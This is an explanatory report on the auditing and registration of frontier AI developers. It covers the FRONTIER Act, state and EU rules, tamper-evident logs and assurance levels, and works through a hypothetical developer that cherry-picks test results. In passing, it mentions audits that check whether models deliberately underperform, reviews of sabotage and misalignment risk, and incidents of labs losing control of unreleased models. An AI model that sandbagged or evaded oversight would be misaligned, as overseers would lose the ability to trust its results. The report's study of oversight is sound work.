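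Malta has tried a smaller version of supervised private auditing. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority, which the government set up in 2018, certifies technology systems at their owners' request. It started with blockchain software and later added AI. The applicant hires a systems auditor that the authority has approved, the auditor tests the system against the authority's guidelines, and the authority decides whether to certify it. Malta has since given the authority a part in enforcing the EU's AI Act. The certification scheme is a useful precedent for approving auditors, but it's a weak guide to how well they would audit a frontier developer, because certification is voluntary and a company that fails loses only the certificate.

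### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two co-sponsors from each party. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The July bill grew out of a much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The 269-page draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Its opening part deals with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the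 House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours. The July bill supplies legislative text for one part of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of check, for developers of different sizes. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It would need an annual compliance audit on terms copied almost word for word from Illinois. The developer would appoint and pay the auditor, and could not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor would have wider access than in Illinois, explicitly including staff and systems. But the audit would test only whether the developer had followed its own framework, while auditors in Illinois also check compliance with the rules on public reports and false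 statements. If Harrow followed every step of its framework and then published a false score, an auditor under the federal bill might not have to mention it.

The bill is also unclear about who would get the full report of this audit. One clause requires the developer to send a redacted copy to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Another requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under the same section to send that official an unredacted copy.

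#### Licensed verifiers

A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years, would need a second, deeper check. It would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess its risk management continuously. To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for the tests and methods it would use.

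An IVO's review would differ greatly from a compliance audit. If Harrow's framework treated a model as dangerous only when it scored above 95 per cent on the intrusion test, a compliance auditor could confirm that Harrow had followed the framework and stop there. An IVO would have to decide whether the framework was good enough and consider the risks of models that Harrow uses only internally.

The House bill sets out the procedure in detail:

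1. The IVO gets timely access, on request, to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer can impose security rules, but only narrow ones, and the IVO must describe any real limit on its access in its report.
2. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to say how it will carry out the corrections that the IVO recommended.
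4. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted version. If an official thinks it has redacted too much, the Under Secretary can read the original and decide.

Because the report would go to the developer and the government at the same time, the developer would have no chance to negotiate over the final report before the government sees it. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an IVO's findings.

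If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After the hearing, the developer could go to court.

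The consequences of less serious findings are less certain. If an IVO decided that Harrow's safeguards were inadequate but that no disaster was imminent, Harrow would have to reply and the public would learn something about the finding, but the bill sets no fine for an unfavourable assessment. It leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory. Most bad findings would probably be of this kind, so those rules could matter more than the emergency power.

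The timetable also has a weak point. If Congress passed the bill by 1 January 2027, the annual compliance audits would begin within a year, about when Illinois's do. But the duty to retain an IVO would begin only a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client, and would never begin without such a licence. If the licence came in January 2028, for example, the largest developers would have until January 2029 to retain an IVO.

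Progress in Congress has been slow. Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and to add rules on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

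### Rival proposals

Anthropic wanted a lighter federal law, and in October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, evaluators would need no licence under the bill, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards, whereas under Anthropic's bill the model would stay in use until the government had persuaded a judge. Anthropic's approach gives companies more protection from mistaken or vindictive orders, but leaves the public less protected from a fast-moving danger.

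In California, SB 813 would use state-certified testers, and a December 2026 bill would place auditors inside the companies, much as Dario Amodei proposed in September. Resident auditors could notice things that never appear in a file prepared for an annual visit, but working every day with the people they are checking could make them less independent.

Another plan, reported in July 2026, would create an industry regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its members fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

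The table compares the arrangements whose terms are clear enough to set side by side.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Access | Who gets the full report | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law; audits from 2028) | Developer | Developer | Necessary materials, unredacted | Developer; the state gets a redacted copy | State can sue for fines |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Company | Company | Not specified | Committee of the company's board | Committee sees that problems are fixed |
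| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developer | Developer | Adequate access to the model | Developer and, within limits, the AI Office | Commission can investigate |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 (law) | Commission | Commission | The model, including source code | Commission | Commission can seek changes or withdrawal |
| Malta (voluntary certificate) | Applicant, from approved auditors | Applicant | As needed for the certificate | The authority | No certificate |
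| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (bill) | Developer | Developer | Necessary materials, staff and systems | Developer; unclear for the government | Government can sue for fines |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO (bill) | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Developer and Under Secretary | Recommended corrections; suspension in an emergency |

Under nearly every law and proposal in the table, the developer picks its own checker. The main exception is the European Commission, the only body in the table that could send an auditor the company did not want.

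### The case for a government inspectorate

A public inspector doesn't depend on the developers it inspects for business. Harrow could replace a private auditor with a friendlier one after a bad report, but it can't replace the European Commission. An agency can also compel answers, compare several developers' files, and act on its findings itself.

Brundage and colleagues cite the government's shortage of specialists and the danger of concentrating power as reasons against this. The FRONTIER Act carries the second risk because it gives the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, a politician, who must consult the more specialised Under Secretary but can act without the Under Secretary's agreement. A Secretary could use the power to punish a company that had fallen out with the president, or refuse to use it against a friendly one. The short time limits and the hearing guard against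 the first abuse but not the second, because no clause requires the Secretary to issue an order.

Some calls for a stronger government role leave room for private auditors. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and five individuals, one of whom was the New York assemblyman Alex Bores. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies", and for mandatory, independent audits. Private auditors could meet that request if they checked developers against public rules.

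This is a good but partial answer to the staffing problem. Writing a safety standard takes fewer people than auditing every developer, but those people need as much expertise. If the government can't hire them, its standards will be vague or out of date, and auditors will go back to checking each company against that company's own framework.

### The case for an industry-funded regulator

An industry body could pay the salaries that engineers expect and change its rules faster than a legislature could. It would also separate paying for inspections from choosing the inspector. If Harrow paid a yearly levy and the body chose Harrow's inspector, the inspector would not need to please Harrow to keep the work. None of the American laws or bills in the table separates the two.

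One objection is that companies would be regulating themselves. In its letter to the Senate, the coalition argues that the AI laboratories "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety", and accuses them of not being fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. FINRA's defenders could reply that brokers do not entirely regulate themselves, because the law requires most of them to join FINRA and a government agency must approve its rules.

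But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm matters much to its budget, whereas an AI regulator might have six. If they paid equal shares, the regulator would lose a sixth of its income when one left. If membership was voluntary, any member could threaten to leave. An industry body for AI would therefore need compulsory membership and a strong public supervisor even more than FINRA does. The White House accord provides neither, though its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

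### The case for licensed private auditors

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act present it as a way to provide "independent oversight for the largest AI developers" without slowing innovation (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, stressed that the bill applies only to the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, not to start-ups. OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment.

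A licensed market also lets several organisations try different methods, which is useful when nobody knows which is best. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise than a company's own staff. It adds, however, that tests often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

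TechNet's complaint about subjective judgments is stronger here than in Illinois. An IVO has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose Harrow-3 would bring $20 billion of benefits, and the disaster it might help cause would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of that disaster is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes easily. If the chance is one in 20, the expected loss is $50 billion and it fails. The verdict depends on whether the chance is above or below 2 per cent, and no present test can measure it that finely, so two competent organisations could read the same logs and reach opposite conclusions.

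Harrow would prefer to hire the one that says one in 1,000. To guard against this, the FRONTIER Act relies mostly on regulations on conflicts of interest and funding, which the Under Secretary would write. It also requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on whether the licensed organisations are independent of the AI industry. Other industries have a long record on whether rules about who pays an auditor make audits more honest.

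The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified failed to reach acceptable levels of safety, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO worried about its licence would therefore have a reason to report every weakness it could find. That might offset its wish to please its client, or it might produce reports with so many warnings that officials couldn't tell which ones mattered.

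The licence matters even more because the courts would have little power over these organisations. The bill protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except where victims can prove by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused deaths or serious injuries. Without some protection, few organisations would accept the work, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. But victims couldn't sue an IVO that was merely negligent, which falls short of what Brundage and colleagues want. The Under Secretary's power to order repeat assessments would allow some public inspection of the auditors' work, though the bill doesn't require a fixed number of them.

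### Should a federal law replace the state audits?

Opponents of the federal proposals object most consistently to their effect on state law. The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The sponsors' summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the Act's targets, and gives no end date for the restriction on states.

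One set of rules would be cheaper for developers than several. It might also be better for auditors, who are few and would waste time repeating similar audits for different states. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories of the Senate letter replied that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that Congress shouldn't replace strong state laws with weaker national ones.

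Replacing Illinois's SB 315 with the federal FRONTIER Act would strengthen some checks and weaken others. The annual audits are nearly the same, but the federal bill's IVOs would go well beyond anything in the Illinois law. The federal bill would also cover companies that spend heavily but earn little. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over three years would need an annual audit under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 315. However, Illinois would lose its auditors' check on false statements, and the federal ban on false statements is narrower, covering only those a developer knowingly makes in its transparency reports. Illinois could keep its own audits if Congress set only minimum requirements. SB 315 already lets a developer comply through a federal regime instead, if that regime includes independent audits at least as strict.

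## What records of AI systems would the body keep?

Under most of these laws and bills, the auditor starts after the developer has finished its tests and must work from whatever records the developer kept. Germer (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, but argued that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

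A contemporaneous record is one made as the event happens. Auditors trust it more than one written later because whoever makes it doesn't yet know what will need explaining. For example, a shop's till prints each sale at the moment of payment, so an owner who wants to hide sales has to bypass the till or tamper with the roll. If he instead writes up the month's sales the night before the audit, he can leave some out and the total will still add up.

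If Harrow ran its intrusion test six times in June and compiled a file for the auditor in August, it could include the run that scored 31 per cent and delete the other five, and the file would look complete. If each run had left a dated entry somewhere Harrow had no access to, the auditor would find six entries and ask about the five missing runs. Records made at the time also have to agree with one another, so to hide a run Harrow would have to alter the test log, the list of jobs on its computers and the engineers' messages consistently.

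The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act mostly requires developers to keep finished documents. A large developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years. The act's section on transparency and reporting does not require anyone to log a test when it starts. The largest developers' licensed verifiers could partly fill this gap. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, they could see records "at any time", which would include records of tests still under way.

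Keeping records promptly also has a drawback. Employees who know that outsiders will read the log may write less in it and discuss a bad result by phone. The best entries are therefore those the testing software makes automatically.

### What a useful entry holds

An entry for Harrow-3 would need to cover the model from training to retirement. The table shows what it might contain.

| Item | When Harrow files it | What an auditor can do with it |
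|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | End of training | Tell which system a later document describes |
| Commitment to the weights | Before testing | Check that the tested and released models are the same file |
| Training compute | Start and end of training | Check whether the model crosses a legal threshold |
| Test plan | Before the first test | See how many runs Harrow planned and how it would score them |
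| Results | Day of each run | Compare the safety report with every run |
| Incidents | Soon after discovery | Look for failures missing from the report |
| Later changes | Before each change goes live | Judge whether the old results still apply |

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it behaves. A cryptographic commitment is a short code computed from a file. The code is tied to the file's exact contents but doesn't reveal them, so Harrow could submit one for the weights without handing over the model.

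The body probably shouldn't keep every record. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a way to grade how independent an audit is. It notes that durable logs may contain personal data, and it proposes protecting only the records that the auditor's opinion will rest on. This keeps the log small, but someone has to guess in advance which records those will be.

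### Existing and proposed registers

The European Union's AI Act provides for an EU-wide database of "high-risk" systems, those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and policing. An entry mainly describes the provider, the system's purpose and whether it is on the market. *Towards an AI Accountability Policy* (Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues, 2023) noted in a later revision that nobody had yet drawn up the database's functional specifications. The act also requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model crosses 10^25 training operations, or when they learn that it will.

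Since March 2022, China has required companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion to file with the Cyberspace Administration within ten working days of launching the service. They must describe the algorithm's type and use, and attach a safety assessment. Regulators learn which companies run which algorithms, but they may learn this only after launch, and the companies write the safety assessments themselves.

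*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a confidential US government register of models somewhat more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, but would not hand over the weights or the data. A developer that filed deceptive information would at least lose its registration. No one could legally deploy or use an unregistered model, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

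Grabowicz and colleagues instead wanted a public register of commercial systems that pose risks to society. It would group systems by intended use and give standard measurements for each group, so that buyers could compare them. For example, a company can advertise how far its self-driving cars travel between crashes, but the figure means little if the cars drive only in good weather. A standard measure would use conditions like those in which people normally drive. However, developers would run the standard tests themselves, automatically, so the register would make their figures easier to compare but would not show that the figures were genuine.

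The two American proposals differ on who should be able to read the register because it serves a different purpose in each. Hadfield and colleagues mainly want the government to know who is building the most powerful models, and the government can act on that information without publishing it. In the other proposal, the register would help buyers compare systems, so buyers need to be able to read it.

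Hadfield later worked with McKernon, Glasser and colleagues on a fuller proposal for national model registries, which would hold both commercial and safety information. Developers would report a model before releasing it to the public. That would inform customers in time, but it would not prevent selective reporting, because the developer would already have seen its test results. A rule tied to public release could also miss a model that the company uses only internally.

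The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a register of companies rather than models. Large developers would have to file their names, addresses, main owners and contact details, and renew the filing every year. The government would publish the register without the contact details. An inspector could use the register to find out whom to contact at a company, but not which models the company has. The bill would also require a separate public report on each new model, in machine-readable form, and an oversight body could use these reports to build a list of released models.

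Even a detailed description of a model also doesn't identify it. If Harrow registers a model of a certain size with certain abilities, it can later produce a slightly different one that fits the same description. A commitment ties the record to the exact model Harrow registered.

### How a commitment works

A commitment relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to recover a file from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two different files with the same hash.

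Harrow could commit to its model in four steps:

1. It takes the file of weights and adds a long random number.
2. It computes the hash of the two together.
3. It sends the 32-byte hash to the oversight body, which records the date.
4. When an auditor wants to check the model, Harrow produces the file and the random number, and the auditor computes the hash again. If it matches, this is the file that Harrow committed to.

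The auditor can do the last step on Harrow's premises, so the weights need never leave the building.

The random number matters most for short records. If Harrow committed to a test score alone, a rival could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which hash matched. With a long random number included, the rival would have to guess that too.

Harrow might try to prepare two different models with the same hash, file the hash, and later reveal whichever model suited it. For a 32-byte hash, the best general method takes about 2^128 attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need about 11 trillion years. A flaw in the hash function could make this much easier, and cryptographers have broken older functions that were once widely used. The body would therefore need a way to move its records to a new function before the old one is broken.

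### How a tamper-evident log works

A commitment stops Harrow from changing its file, but the body could still lose or replace the commitment. A tamper-evident log is a list of records built so that any later change or deletion can be detected. The usual design is the Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s.

Suppose the log has only four records, A, B, C and D.

1. The body computes the hash of each record.
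2. It joins the hashes of A and B and computes the hash of the pair, then does the same for C and D.
3. It joins the two results and computes one final hash, the root.

To prove that C is in the log, the body supplies two hashes, one for D and one for the pair A and B. The checker hashes C, joins the result to D's hash and hashes the pair. The checker then joins this new hash to the one for A and B and hashes them together. If the final hash equals the published root, C is in the log exactly as the body first recorded it.

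Each time the number of records doubles, the proof grows by one hash. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records has 20 levels above the records, so to prove that any one record is present, the body supplies 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Sending the hashes of all the records would take about 33.6 million bytes. The proof also reveals nothing useful about anyone else's records, provided that each record includes a random number. A journalist could therefore check that Harrow's test plan was in the log without reading Google's.

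The proof is reliable only if the root is, and a log keeper could delete a record, rebuild the tree and publish a new root. To prevent this, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that outside witnesses vouch for the roots. Their model is certificate transparency, a system of public logs that help people catch fraudulent website certificates. The witnesses keep the old roots, and as the log grows, its keeper has to supply a short proof that the new tree still contains the old one unchanged. The witnesses can also compare roots to catch a keeper who shows one version of the log to developers and another to the public.

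This also protects developers. An official who had fallen out with Harrow could not add an invented incident to last year's records without changing a root that the witnesses already held.

### Filing early in the specimen case

Suppose Harrow finishes training Harrow-3 on 1 June and files a commitment to the weights on 2 June. On 5 June it files its plan for the Network Intrusion Test, which is to run the test six times, with stated tools and time limits, and publish the average. It runs the tests between 9 and 12 June, and the testing software files each result the same day. Harrow releases the model on 30 June.

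If Harrow releases a different version from the one it tested, the hash of the released model won't match the entry of 2 June. An auditor needs only the two hashes to detect this, but confirming that the file he is checking is the one used to serve customers takes a separate technique, either attestation or recomputation. A mismatch can also have a legitimate cause, since compressing the weights to make the model cheaper to run changes the hash as completely as replacing the model does. Harrow would have to file each such change and either explain why the old test results still apply or run the tests again.

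The test plan lets the auditor check whether Harrow calculated its published score the way it said it would. Suppose the six runs gave 31, 38, 44, 49, 53 and 61 per cent, an average of 46. If Harrow publishes 31, the auditor can see that it promised the average but reported the minimum. He can also see that two of the six runs were above Harrow's danger threshold, which readers of the safety report would probably want to know.

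Harrow could try to get round this by filing 20 different sealed plans and opening only the one that turned out well. To prevent this, the body would have to require developers to open every plan they file, and it would have to treat any plan they can't produce as a failure. Harrow could also practise in secret on 3 June, see which settings gave low scores, and then file a plan that used them. The log wouldn't show the practice runs, so only outside evidence, such as an account of what Harrow's chips were doing that day, could expose them.

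### What an intact log can miss

A signed and witnessed tamper-evident log exposes changes made to a record after it is entered, but it can't show that the record was false from the start. If an employee enters 31 instead of 61 before Harrow files the result, the hash will be computed from 31, and every later check will confirm that nobody has altered the entry. Ghanem and Al-Bander make this distinction in their evidence grades, which rank records by who could have changed or invented them unnoticed. The log is still useful if an investigation begins, because Harrow can't quietly correct the false entry.

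A record kept honestly and never altered may also cover less than it appears to. Ghanem and Al-Bander report figures from a company that checks whether public web pages have changed. The company made 4,734 observations of 3,413 addresses, using software that stopped reading after 8,388,608 bytes. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of them. At 74 of these, the software returned exactly the maximum number of bytes. The other eight sent compressed data, which the software cut off at the limit and which then expanded beyond it.

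If only half of a page is read before it is hashed, the hash is still valid for that half. Someone could sign the hash, put it in a log and have it witnessed, and no check on the log would show that the other half was missing.

The log should use hashes rather than a simpler check, such as comparing page lengths. The same company found 298 pages whose hash had changed between observations, and 294 of those were exactly as long as before. Comparing only the lengths would have missed almost 99 per cent of the changes.

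These figures come from one company's measurements of web pages, so they don't show how often AI test logs are incomplete. But the same fault could easily occur in those logs. An agent attacking a network can produce a very long transcript. If Harrow's software kept only the first eight megabytes and the model broke in near the end, the saved record would make it look as if the model had failed.

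Ghanem and Al-Bander's remedy is to attach a "declared scope" to every important record, a device they take from the company's own report. The declaration has three parts:

- whether the observation finished
- the population it came from
- what was left out, with a reason for each kind of exclusion

For Harrow's test, the declaration might state that all six runs finished, that they were the only runs between 9 and 12 June, and that Harrow excluded nothing. If a record has no such declaration, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part observed. The audit report also gives the share of important records that have a declaration.

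Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the declaration separate from the evidence grade because whether a record is complete is a different question from whether it is genuine. Harrow could lie in the declaration too, but an auditor could compare that specific statement with the job list, whereas a log file alone doesn't show what is missing.

### Objections to registration

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues doubt that any simple criterion can identify which models need registering. Researchers have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk. Size and training compute are easier to measure, but better methods let smaller models do what only large ones could do before. Developers can also make a model more capable after release by retraining it or connecting it to new tools.

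The U.S. House bill partly addresses the last point by counting the computing power used for later training towards its threshold, but a model can gain new tools without more training. The bill also lets the government raise the threshold but not lower it, which would be a problem if Guha and colleagues are right that regulators may have to keep lowering size thresholds as small models improve. A register could supplement the compute threshold with a test of abilities, as Hadfield and colleagues proposed, although this brings back the problem of choosing the test.

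A wide register might collect more records than anyone could read. Hugging Face already hosted more than 120,000 models when Guha and colleagues wrote, and registering even a small share of them could overwhelm an agency. The difficulty is that people have to check whether the entries are true. Storage is not a problem, as the 640-byte proof shows. A high compute threshold would cut the number of developers covered to a manageable few, but it would miss some dangerous smaller models. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers fees to pay for their register.

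Even a well-established register can fail if nobody enforces its rules. Guha and colleagues cite the US database in which sponsors of clinical trials must record their results. In one sample, almost 55 per cent of trials had broken the reporting rules. Late reporting could bring fines of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing them. A log could automatically flag a missing entry on the day it was due, which would save inspectors some work, but officials would still have to act on the flag.

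Companies may also design models that avoid meeting the criteria. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia made slower ones that fell just below the limit, and Guha and colleagues expect similar behaviour from AI developers. Hadfield and colleagues reply that a registration rule helps to reveal who is trying to avoid it, since most responsible companies will comply. This works when the authorities already know that the unregistered model exists. Hadfield and colleagues also propose a ban on using unregistered models, which is a stronger answer because an evader would lose its law-abiding customers, but a model that Harrow uses only internally has no customers. The penalty for failing to register under the FRONTIER Act is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which some large developers could afford to ignore.

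Developers worry most about secrecy, because a register of every laboratory's training methods and test results would be very valuable to competitors and foreign spies. Hadfield and colleagues would keep model weights out of the register, protect the rest with strong security and require officials to respect trade secrets. The public would then have to trust the register's contents without being able to check them.

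Commitments offer a compromise. Harrow can keep its most sensitive files and give the body only their hashes, so that a thief who broke into the register would get only meaningless characters. Harrow would then be responsible for keeping the files safe, because a hash is useless if the file behind it has disappeared. Rivals might also learn from the timing of filings, since a burst could mean that Harrow was about to release a model. To hide this, the body could publish one root a day covering all developers.

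## What does it mean to prove a claim at several levels?

"Multi-level proof" has no standard definition. Here it means any scheme for reporting both how strong the evidence for a claim is and what kind of cheating it would remain reliable despite. Readers need both, because an auditor can be very confident that Harrow added up its logs correctly without having considered whether Harrow invented them.

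Two proposals from 2026 go into the most detail. Brundage and colleagues grade an audit mainly by how long it lasts and how much the auditor can see, while Ghanem and Al-Bander grade it by how independent it is. The same audit can therefore score well under one scheme and badly under the other.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Auditors at each level also have the access given at lower levels.

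| Level | Duration | Access | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; an organisation chart and written statements | Private tests for dangerous abilities; some attempts to defeat the safeguards; a few interviews |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | A partial view inside the main systems; samples of training and test logs; records of chip use; internal safety documents; staff in several departments | Rerunning some of the company's tests; longer attacks on the safeguards; checking whether a model underperforms on purpose; comparing practice with policy |
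| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Every model, inside and out; training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | Automated monitoring of models and chips; reviewing big decisions as the company makes them |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all the company's infrastructure; its buildings and hardware | Several separate audit teams; unannounced inspections; taking chips apart to look for tampering; rewards for whistleblowers |

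At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic safeguards that fail, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It will miss abilities that take skill to draw out, hidden systems, and anything else the company deliberately conceals. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

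At AAL-2 the auditor relies mostly on evidence it has gathered itself. It can catch sloppy safety work, companies that don't follow their own policies, and cherry-picked test results. For example, it might conclude that it had reproduced the company's tests and that the company had followed its own release procedure. But it assumes that the samples it saw were typical and that nobody was actively deceiving it, so it can miss a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud.

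Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 mostly catch error and negligence, while those at AAL-3 and AAL-4 are also meant to catch deliberate deception. An AAL-3 auditor should detect most concealment, and could report that its records of chip use rule out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size. A company that had tampered with the monitoring equipment could still fool the auditor, as could several parties working together. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical outsider would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

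AAL-4 is for that outsider. The auditors assume that the company is well funded and will cheat whenever it can, and they look for small hidden training runs and secret copies of a model with its safeguards removed. They might conclude that chip attestation and cryptographic logs show that the company complied with limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts at evasion. The remaining risk is a completely new trick or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

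Accountants already use a simpler version of this scale. For limited assurance, an accountant mostly asks questions and looks for figures that seem odd, then reports finding nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. For reasonable assurance, the standard for a full audit, the accountant tests the underlying evidence and states that the accounts are fair. The example conclusions for AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ similarly. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that in some fields an AAL-1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit at all. Their top level, AAL-4, has no equivalent in accounting, where even reasonable assurance can miss a well-organised fraud. They took the idea for it from arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

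### What audits had reached by December 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but called both dates uncertain and dependent on large investments starting soon. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described his research institute's planned audit pilots as going "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100".

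Much of the public evidence since then comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. At first, it mainly reviewed documents. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, and METR thought the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions made the results weak evidence about risk.

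A reviewer can find a bad argument by reading an unredacted document, as happened in May, but AAL-1 also requires the auditor to test the model. One of METR's reviews from as late as October does not meet that standard. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

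METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month and assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. An auditor who tests only released products would miss those agents.

For METR's most in-depth study of one company, staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace.

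METR also used this access to check one of Anthropic's published claims. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

This was close to AAL-2 in length and access, but it covered one subject and came a few months later than Brundage and colleagues had expected. A full AAL-2 audit would look at more of the company's practices. According to Lorica, METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

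Two developers moved towards giving outside assessors deeper access in late 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

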